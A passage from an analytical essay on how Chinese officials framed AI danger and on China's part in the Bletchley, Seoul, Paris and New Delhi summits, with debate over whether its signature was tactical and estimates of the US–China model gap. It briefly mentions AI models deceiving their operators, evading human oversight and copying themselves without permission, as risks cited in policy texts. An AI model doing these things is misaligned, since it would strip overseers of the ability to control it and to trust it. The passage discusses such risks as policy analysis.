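Officials used two older terms for much of what they said about danger. One is *kekong*, "controllable", which, like the English adjective, doesn't specify who should control AI, or against whom. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2026 collection of comments by specialists, that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In Zhang's speech it also means that people can stop the machine, a meaning Western safety researchers would recognise.

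The preference for domestic technology is clearest in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". At a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to the official Chinese summary, Xi wanted the basic hardware and software of AI to be *zizhu kekong*, so that China would not depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Safety researchers call a model controllable if it obeys its operators. A Chinese model that runs on Chinese chips can be controllable in Xi's sense even if it deceives its operators, while an American model that always obeys them is not, because Washington can withdraw it from the Chinese market.

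*Shikong* ("loss of control") shares the syllable *kong* ("control") with *kekong* ("controllable"), but it describes an accident rather than a quality, so it is harder to apply to a supply chain or a censorship rule. The idea of losing control of AI was already circulating in 2023. On 26 May, at a state-backed forum to which Xi had sent a congratulatory letter, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to the danger by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted the countries with advanced AI to agree on rules, but he said that a country had to reach the card table before it could influence the game.

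The other term is *dixian siwei*, "bottom-line thinking". An official who practises it imagines the worst outcome, decides what he cannot allow to happen, and prepares for it. Xinhua's translators rendered the term as "worst-case" scenarios in the account of the May meeting. Zhang used the same image when he called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld".

The idea resembles the precautionary principle in European policy, which lets authorities act against a serious danger before they have scientific proof of it. Both give weight to unlikely disasters. A Chinese scientist who wants officials to take AI catastrophe seriously can therefore appeal to a way of thinking they already respect.

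The precautionary principle can justify restricting a product, and regulators often combine it with a requirement that the maker show the product is safe. The scientists at Ditchley wanted such a requirement for frontier models. Bottom-line thinking, by contrast, does not establish who bears the burden of proof. An official could practice it by writing an emergency plan or by stockpiling chips in case the United States cut off supplies.

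The term "bottom-line thinking" does not show any special concern about AI, because officials apply it to almost anything that could go badly wrong. In April 2025, for example, when China's economy was under growing pressure from abroad, Xinhua reported that the Politburo had called for stronger bottom-line thinking and full contingency plans in economic work.

### The threat the state already had in mind

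China's leaders did not need the pause letter to think of AI as a security matter. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was already securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced this to old anxieties about China's technological weakness, to the needs of regime security and to competition between the great powers. (He is a different person from Yi Zeng, the scientist.)

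In his account, the central government is the securitizing actor, and its audience is the people whose effort it wants. If the threat is that China will fall behind, the remedy is to develop AI faster. A Chinese official could therefore sincerely agree with the pause letter's signatories that AI was a matter of survival, yet conclude that China should speed up its development.

Jinghan Zeng thought the strategy helped to win over people at home, but could push China towards an inward-looking technological nationalism that would damage its AI industry and its hope of leading the world.

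He later applied the argument to 2023 in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), where he describes Chinese fears that OpenAI's chatbot would leave China behind the United States and threaten its ideology and regime. He explains China's rules on generative AI as a way of preserving domestic stability. This fits the commission's statement of 30 May, which mentioned political security and AI together.

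The Party's national security doctrine had made the connection easy. In 2014 Xi told the commission's first meeting that national security must have political security as its root and economic security as its foundation, with military, cultural and social security as safeguards. Tsinghua University (2023) reproduced the passage for a national security education day, two weeks before the Politburo's remark on AI. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, found that Chinese leaders still put political security at the centre and stressed prevention.

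This breadth is a problem for Jinghan Zeng's argument, though, because securitization is supposed to justify exceptional measures. If the economy, culture and data are all permanently matters of national security, adding AI to the list may be routine administration. The 2017 plan mobilised people and money on a large scale, but Chinese plans for electric cars do the same. Zeng has stronger evidence about what the state feared than about whether it treated AI as an emergency.

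### Acceptance, partial acceptance or another threat

Zhang accepted a good part of the Western warnings. Speaking for the Chinese state, he said that AI might exceed "human cognitive boundaries" and that people had to be able to stop it. But he did not mention the scale of the possible disaster, and he treated restraint as something to have ready for a critical moment.

The National Security Commission's statement concerned the security of the Chinese state, and the likely danger was people using data and AI against it. Nothing in the summary suggests that AI might act against its makers, so the statement is better read as describing a different threat. The Politburo's single sentence in April is too vague to show which threat it meant.

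Concern for political security can overlap with fear of an AI catastrophe. An AI system that nobody could correct would threaten the Party's rule along with everything else, so even a leader who cared only about the Party would have reason to fear it. He might describe that fear in the language of political security, because Chinese officials use that language to raise serious dangers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the language alone whether an official fears such a system or has only the ordinary worry about subversive chatbots.

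At the end of 2023, Gao Wen wrote in Party newspapers about the possible extinction of humanity, so censorship is a poor explanation for the missing word. Unlike a scientist, a spokesman normally keeps to wording that the leadership has approved, and it had approved "risk" and "controllable".

Comparing what officials told different audiences, one of the tests described earlier, counts somewhat against the view that their concern was genuine. The clearest official language on human control came in a speech to foreign governments, while the Politburo, talking to officials at home, put development first. But the commission also spoke to officials at home about danger, though of a different kind, so it is hard to argue that officials simply expressed alarm to foreigners and optimism to the Chinese.

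### Xi on loss of control, 2025 and 2026

The leadership's wording changed slowly. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows Xi mostly concerned with gaining superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips and software. He also asked for new laws and for monitoring of technological risks.

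In January 2026, at another Politburo study session, Xi warned of loss of control, *shikong*, while discussing future technologies in general. The defence ministry used even this narrower word to criticise the United States on 11 March, when a reporter asked about the American military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that people must direct military AI and prevent *shikong*, which the ministry translated as "Technological Runaway" in its English headline. He objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty.

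In July, Xi spoke of loss of control over AI in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati describes this as his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. The speech was public, whereas outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest earlier remarks on AI. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. Inherent risks presumably arise from the technology itself, and secondary ones from its effects on society.

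Arcesati thinks the distinction may indicate a worry about flaws in the design of models, and that the choice of words may indicate a stronger fear that AI could behave unpredictably. But it is unclear to her from the speech and other policy signals whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about alignment risks, meaning systems that pursue unintended goals. An essay in the Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before Xi spoke, suggested to her a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose this kind of control even if its AI systems worked as intended.

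Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, gives a more political explanation in the same collection. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, and they treated the dangers of the most capable models as remote while Chinese models lagged behind. As those models approached the frontier, the leaders had more reason to show that they shared other countries' concerns, since China could not lead the world on AI without addressing them. This supports the view that the leaders were seeking international standing, but the same facts also fit genuine concern, because the danger is closer when a Chinese company may build one of the most capable systems within a year. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

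In the same speech Xi called for new AI laws, technical systems for monitoring risk and emergency response mechanisms. He also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, attributes that commitment partly to the chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A company cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded, so Zhang's stop button would not work on them.

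## China at Bletchley Park: invitation, speech and signature

On 1 November 2023 the Chinese government signed a statement that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain, the host, had invited China despite objections from some members of the prime minister's party.

### The dispute over the invitation

The invitation became public on 19 September, during a row about Chinese spying at Westminster. Police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act (LBC, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, 2023). James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the invitation by saying that China was a leading nation in AI. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, then warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post.

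On 26 October Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him in a letter to withdraw China's invitation. She posted the letter on X, according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. The Independent reports that she argued China had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of state control. She thought the concerns that had led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should also have applied to the summit, and that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed there.

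Sunak defended the invitation the same day in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He also read out the extinction statement in full, but described a complete loss of control as the most unlikely and extreme case and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He promised to push for the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks. According to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, Beijing had accepted by then, but he could not say with "100% certainty" that its officials would come.

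Truss saw China as part of the threat, while Sunak thought it had to accept the warning. Her argument about compliance would have been stronger against a treaty, because the summit's declaration committed its signatories to very little. But her side of the party had some effect. On the day the summit opened, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said there would be sessions for "like-minded countries" that it might not be appropriate for China to join.

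### Wu Zhaohui's speech

China sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had suggested that summer that ChatGPT would bring a new industrial revolution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI also sent people, including Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Concordia's favourable account of China's role therefore comes from a participant.

Wu spoke at the opening session, on a stage he shared with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. He made these points, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters, and Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023):

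- AI should always remain under human control.
- Governments should set up a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and use AI itself to help prevent risks.
- All countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI.
- Countries should share knowledge of AI and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms.
- Developing countries should have more say in governing AI, and other countries should help close the gaps in technology and in the capacity to govern it.
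- China would help to build an international mechanism with broad participation.

Wu's sentences on human control and on testing by risk level follow the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. They are poor evidence of what Wu or his ministry thought about frontier AI, though they show that he was speaking with the leadership's approval. The strongest statement Xinhua attributes to the delegation is that AI governance bears on "the fate of all of humanity". None of the three reports records Wu mentioning extinction or explaining how people might lose control.

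Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, took the speech's line about equal rights as a complaint about American restrictions on chips (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). He also pointed out that China benefits when foreign companies release their models openly, and that some people in the West were moving away from the practice because they feared misuse.

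Wu's call for open release is hard to reconcile with his call for human control, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. Yi Zeng, a scientist who had signed the pause letter, differed with Wu, the official representing the state, over the safety of open release. At the summit, Zeng summed up his discussion group's worries about open-source AI. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from open software such as Linux, but large models raised so many concerns that people had to ask whether the practice could continue.

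### What the declaration contains

The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's benefits. It says AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and welcomes efforts to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms. It then discusses AI's use in housing, jobs, health care and justice, and lists fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content among the matters that need attention.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) turns to frontier AI only in its fourth paragraph. It names two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something its makers did not want. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They said these risks arose partly because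 people did not fully understand what the models could do and so found it hard to predict.

In the declaration's central sentence, the signatories affirmed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not say how many people such a catastrophe might affect, and the declaration does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "humanity". Sunak, the host, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech six days earlier, but the governments at Bletchley endorsed milder wording.

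The rest of the text concerns what the signatories would do about it.

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | They would work together to identify and understand frontier risks | They would act on those risks "as appropriate" |
| National policy | Each country would build policies based on risk | Approaches could differ with national circumstances, and classifying risks was optional |
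| Developers | Makers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing | Governments would only "encourage" openness about developers' plans, and named no required test |
| Research | They would support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | They set no budget and named no members |
| Poorer countries | They welcomed policies that help developing countries build up their AI capacity | No country promised any particular help |
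| Later meetings | They looked forward to meeting again in 2024 | They set no decisions for that meeting |

The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total, and "national circumstances" twice. It sets no threshold above which a model would need approval, and it provides for no inspector and no penalty.

According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the participants did discuss stronger measures. Some suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should test models early in training. Another idea was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. These proposals resemble what Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the other scientists at Ditchley had asked for in October. The participants left all of them for later meetings.

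China therefore gave the declaration formal support while conceding very little. It committed itself to more talks and research, which it had said it wanted anyway. Several passages also suited its usual demands, especially those on the digital divide and on national circumstances, though India, Brazil or Kenya could have asked for the same wording. The references to human rights were probably not a major concession, since Beijing has often signed such phrases. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of AI for surveillance at home runs somewhat counter to the values it signs up to in international agreements.

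The description of the danger is more interesting than the commitments. In July China's ambassador to the UN had spoken of risks "beyond human control" without explaining how they might arise. In November his government agreed to a text that attributes them to a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people intend, which is close to how Western safety researchers explain loss of control. Nothing that China's leaders and diplomats had said on their own in 2023 was as specific. Still, governments agree to many phrases in joint texts that they would not have chosen, and China would have been conspicuous if it had travelled to Bletchley and been the only country to refuse.

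### Who was absent on the second day

China was not part of the agreement on testing that Sunak announced on 2 November. The participating governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results where it was safe, work towards common methods and explore lending each other staff. The UK government's statement lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, and describes the risks to test for as matters of "national security, safety and society". None of the companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit.

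China's absence was less unusual than the news coverage implied. Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration were outside the testing arrangement, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. But China was the only one of the 18 with an AI industry that could compete with America's, so its absence left a much larger gap in the scheme for testing frontier models than the others' did.

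Wu's whereabouts that Thursday were unclear at first. He did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak, who did not answer directly, why China had been left out. On Friday the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). When reporters asked why he had been absent from the public events, the ministry referred them to the British government, which declined to comment on individual countries.

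There may have been two meetings. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called a "small group of like-minded senior representatives", including the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission. The chair's summary separately mentions a commitment by "digital ministers" to work together on a scientific report. If Wu sat with the ministers while Sunak and the company heads agreed on testing, both governments' accounts would be accurate.

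Britain appears to have kept China out of the leaders' session. Dowden had more or less announced this the day before, and the governments in the testing arrangement wrote of cooperating with others that had "aligned interests". CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers of the next summit reused Britain's invitation list, which allowed China to attend only the ministerial meeting. Reuters also considered the possibility that Wu was left out simply because he was junior to the other participants.

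It is less clear whether China would have joined the testing arrangement if Britain had asked. The ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal, so somebody may have put it to Wu. Beijing would have had reasons to refuse, and American officials to keep it out, because the arrangement involved testing for national security risks and sharing the results with Washington. China's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that it had rejected outside testing in November 2023.

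China took part in one practical outcome of the summit. All the countries there welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be written by a group chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and Sunak announced that every country would nominate experts to advise it. This also required little of the countries, but it gave the job of describing the danger to a group of scientists rather than a host government.

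### How the signature was presented

British ministers presented China's signature as a diplomatic success. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some had said "we shouldn't even invite China", while others had thought Britain could never get an agreement with it. He said both groups were wrong. Talking to Elon Musk afterwards, he was more modest and called the signature "a good start". Donelan called Chinese officials' decision to attend a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

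The declaration's signatories, China included, agreed only that the most capable AI models had the potential for catastrophic harm, but some of the press claimed more than that. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), from the British trade site Silicon UK, reported that they had all agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity". A reader of such a report could easily have concluded that Beijing had accepted the extinction warning.

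American coverage focused on the rivalry. Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry* called China's agreement a "rare move". A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW covered Wu's offer of cooperation alongside the latest American restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who saw the summit as the United States and China coming together was missing "the forest for the trees", because Washington had declared something close to economic war on China. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, answered that Washington and Moscow had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while on terrible terms.

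Chinese state media gave more space to China's proposals than to the danger. Before the summit, according to China Daily, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that Wu was expected to stress the importance of Xi's initiative and convey the concerns of developing countries. Xinhua's dispatch of 1 November from Bletchley covers the delegation's proposals in detail but does not mention the declaration. A commentary in China Daily (2023) on 6 November mentioned it and described its spirit as similar to that of China's initiative.

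Global Times was blunter about both the danger and the West. Its *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) began by stating that the signatories had declared AI a catastrophic risk to humanity, the same exaggeration as in the British press. Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at a university in Nanjing, told the newspaper that people would one day see the declaration as the origin of AI governance. He thought that China could speak for the "Global South", a broad term for developing countries, and offer an alternative to Western regulation.

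The reporters then accused Western countries of hypocrisy for courting China in some areas of AI while trying to "alienate and crack down on" it in others. As evidence, they cited Dowden's remark about like-minded countries and earlier reports that the British government had considered barring Chinese delegates from half the sessions because of spying, a reason they called an unfounded excuse. Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, accused the like-minded countries of following America in forming a "small circle" against China.

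The complaint had some basis. Britain had asked China to help with a danger it called global, then kept China out of the meeting where governments and companies agreed on testing. A British official might have replied that a government can discuss a shared danger with a rival without giving it the results of national security tests. Qin criticised how the organisers treated China, but neither he nor the reporters questioned the warning itself.

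All these Chinese reports except CCTV's appeared in English, so they are better evidence of how China wanted foreigners to see the signature than of what it told its own people. Global Times notes that the science ministry published Wu's speech on its website, which at least made his words available to Chinese officials. The little evidence from within China suggests that audiences there heard mainly about their country's contribution to global governance.

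### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more demanding texts, and China signed none of them. The first two came from a leaders' session to which the organisers had not invited China. The ten countries and the European Union that had joined the Bletchley testing arrangement adopted both, promising to promote "democratic values" and to build a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

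The third text is more revealing because China was present. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) reports that China took part in the ministers' talks on the second day but did not sign their statement. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it. The 27 included every country at Bletchley except China, Brazil and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were among them, so the statement was acceptable to countries other than America's close allies.

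The ministers who signed wanted to identify thresholds beyond which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives examples of severe risk. A model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also recognised their role in promoting credible outside evaluation of dangerous models developed in their own countries.

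China did not sign the ministers' text in Seoul, although the text was still not binding and Chinese officials had reportedly been enthusiastic about the scientists' similar red lines in Beijing two months before. It may have had reasons other than disbelief. China had no AI safety institute at the time, and it may have objected to endorsing the ministers' text after the organisers had kept China out of the leaders' meeting. But it had also been outside the leaders' session at Bletchley, and had signed there. The obvious difference is that the Seoul ministers were more specific about what governments should do.

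China behaved similarly over military AI. In 2023 it was one of about 60 countries that endorsed a general "call to action" in The Hague. In 2024 it did not endorse a more practical "blueprint" at a second meeting, also in Seoul, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the first meeting as an effort to create shared understanding and the second as a move towards action.

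The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement while the United States and Britain refused. Beijing sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Xi's special representative, who far outranked Wu. RTHK (2025) quotes him as offering to work with other countries to safeguard security and share achievements in AI. DW (2025) reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against "excessive regulation".

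The French hosts had made safety only one of five topics, and the signatories called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. China's signature in Paris is therefore weak evidence about whether it feared losing control of AI, though it does show that Beijing was willing to sign a summit text without Washington. Chinese media, which had complained in 2023 that Western governments were leaving China out, could now point out that two Western governments had declined to sign. China Daily (2025) reported that analysts thought the American absence gave Xi's initiative "greater relevance".

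Three months later China and Britain held a dialogue on AI in Beijing. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, co-chaired it, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The internet regulator and the science ministry also sent officials. The contact that Sunak had defended against Truss thus continued after his government left office and after the disagreement in Paris.

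At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the final declaration, a broad and voluntary text about spreading the benefits of AI.

| Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley testing arrangement, November 2023 | Not a participant, probably not invited | Participant | Participant |
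| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | Not invited | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Present, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China signed the broad texts, in which governments also promised attention to developing countries, but none that dealt with testing or with thresholds for dangerous models. Its absence from the Seoul ministerial statement suggests that it would not have signed a stronger declaration at Bletchley in 2023. That does not prove that Chinese officials disbelieved the passage on catastrophic harm, since a government can fear a danger and still refuse to let rivals help define how it must respond. The American refusal in Paris also shows that governments do not sign every mild text. China could have stayed away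 from Bletchley, but it attended and signed without objecting to the sentence about catastrophe.

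## The case that the signature was tactical

Sceptics argue that China attended the summit and signed the declaration because it stood to benefit, whatever its leaders believed about AI. In 2023 China was behind the United States in AI, and Washington was restricting its supply of advanced chips. By joining in talk of a shared danger, China might gain time, slow the American laboratories or make the chip controls harder to defend, and signing had almost no downside.

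Bill Drexel, the American think-tank analyst who doubted that the summit had brought the two countries together, suggested several tactical reasons Beijing might have had for signing in a TIME article published the day after the summit ended (Henshall and Gordon, 2023). He did not claim to know Beijing's motives.

### China's weakness in 2023

China was behind in AI. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall and Gordon that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's Ernie Bot even when the user wrote in Chinese. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the chip controls of October 2022 looked like a major and perhaps existential risk to Chinese AI. Their early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American designer Nvidia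 made new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody knew that in late 2022, and Washington moved to restrict the new chips too, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Chinese economy was also weak. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

China therefore had a strong motive to seek relief, but being behind also gave it a reason to be genuinely afraid. If an AI system had escaped its makers' control in 2023, the makers would most likely have been American, and Chinese officials would have had no say in the precautions.

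### What China could have gained

Drexel's remark about gaining time was about the scientists who co-wrote the October paper "Managing AI Risks", including Andrew Yao, not about the diplomats. Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so he suspected that the Chinese authors had cleared the paper with officials first. He told Henshall and Gordon that approval might mean officials were worried, or that China saw some other advantage in the discussion, if only more time to develop its own models.

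It isn't obvious how talking would have bought China time. Chinese laboratories could keep working whether or not diplomats were meeting, so China gained time only if the Americans held something back during the talks. They did not, and the tightened chip rule took effect within days of Xi's meeting with Biden. The signature could still have been a tactic that failed, and China's refusal to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul would fit a government that had tried cooperation and gained nothing from it. But the chip controls were still in place when China signed again in Paris in February 2025.

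Drexel also thought that Chinese leaders might come to believe that export controls had made it impossible to keep pace, and might then push for stricter international safety measures to hinder American development. A government with that aim should ask for strict rules that bind the leading country first. The pause letter had proposed such a rule, a cap at the level of GPT-4, which no Chinese model had reached, but Beijing never took it up.

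At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui defended the open release of AI models, which fits an attempt to catch up much better than an attempt to slow everyone down. When an American company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can download them and build on them. They gain most if American companies keep advancing and publishing, and a freeze would leave them with nothing new to copy.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to escape the wind. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. By one estimate, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but the Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of that lead by training their models on the answers of American ones. They also save money by waiting until techniques are proven and datasets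 are cheap. These estimates are for 2026 and rest on scarce evidence, but the logic would also have applied in 2023, so a Chinese strategist who understood it would have been in no hurry to stop OpenAI.

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that China was after technology, since open release would supply some. Wu's position also sits badly with his call for human control, but it does not prove that he thought the danger imaginary. Open release had long been normal practice in the field, and some people defend it on safety grounds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2026 that outside researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and build defences, as Hajdari reports. (Huang sells the chips that such models run on.)

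The remaining possible motive is opposition to the chip controls. If AI endangers everyone, it seems odd to cut off a partner whose help is needed, and Drexel heard a complaint about the controls in Wu's speech. Chinese diplomats sometimes combined the two subjects, as Zhang Jun had at the Security Council in July. But they could object to the controls without the AI warnings. When Washington tightened the controls in October, the foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

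### Useful and sincere

The sceptics are right that signing required little commitment. The signature therefore doesn't prove belief, but the low commitment doesn't prove that it was tactical either.

A weaker party can believe a warning that it also gains from, so the gain does not show that it is lying. The owner of a small fishing boat who supports a catch limit for large trawlers will profit from the limit, but he may also have noticed that the fish are disappearing.

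Drexel's broadest argument was about how China treats shared concerns. He said American diplomats try to keep issues such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the rest of the relationship, but find that China "chronically subordinates" them to its manoeuvring against the United States. He described this as the perception "on the American side, at least", and gave no examples. If the diplomats are right, Beijing would keep an agreement on AI only until dropping it offered an advantage over the United States.

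Robert Trager, an AI governance specialist at Oxford, cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an example of cooperation between enemies. He concluded that China and the United States could cooperate on common interests without first improving their overall relations. He also doubted that Washington could govern AI for long by restricting exports and coordinating with its allies.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that rivals can cooperate and that an agreement can be both self-interested and sincere. It is a weaker precedent for a pause in AI development, because it mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while the two superpowers kept theirs. The closest equivalent for AI would be a joint effort to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Limiting the Chinese and American laboratories themselves would require much more of both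 governments.

Drexel's and Trager's observations are compatible, because a government can put its rivalry first and still fear the common danger. Washington did something similar when it tightened the chip controls two weeks before its commerce secretary shared a stage with Wu.

Other analysts thought AI might steady relations between China and the United States. In *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim quotes Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, who called the Bletchley Declaration "very significant" and AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the coming meeting between Xi and Biden. A foreign policy expert suggested that AI and climate change could become "new ballast stones" for the relationship. Sim reports that the two countries had not signed an international agreement together since a 2018 deal on fishing in the Arctic.

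The most plausible tactical explanation for the signature is that China wanted calmer relations with Washington. The timing fits well, since Xi met Biden two weeks after the summit. This motive is also milder than the others, because it does not require Chinese leaders to have wanted to deceive anyone or hold anyone back.

### How far the gap has closed

If China accepted the warnings because it was behind, its acceptance should have weakened as it caught up.

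By one popular measure, China has almost caught up. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. In the usual chess formula, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote depends on the difference in points, *d*:

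P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 300-point difference gives the American model about an 85% chance of winning, and a 39-point difference gives it about 56%. The 2.7% American lead that newspapers took from these ratings means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Stanford HAI, the institute that published the comparison, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

But voters judge which answer they prefer, which is not the same as what a model can do. Estimates of China's lag in months suggest that a substantial gap remains:

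- Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has varied between four months and 14.
- Britain's AI Security Institute found that in mid-2026 leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
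- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in 2026 and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a steady gap, and that the center probably has a political agenda.
- David Sacks, who had been the White House's adviser on AI, gave the United States a lead of six to nine months in June 2026, as reported in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).
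- Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months. Washington had made it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

All these figures are uncertain. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, but their confidence intervals overlap slightly. The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding ranking. That same month, it scored 32.2% in a British and American test of cyberattack ability, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Release dates can also mislead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American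 lead because American companies often keep their best models private for a while, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

In March 2023, Zhou Hongyi estimated China's lag at two years. In 2026, most estimates were between four and nine months. China had gained enough ground that, if the signature was tactical, its interest in AI's dangers should have declined somewhat.

### Whether official concern fell

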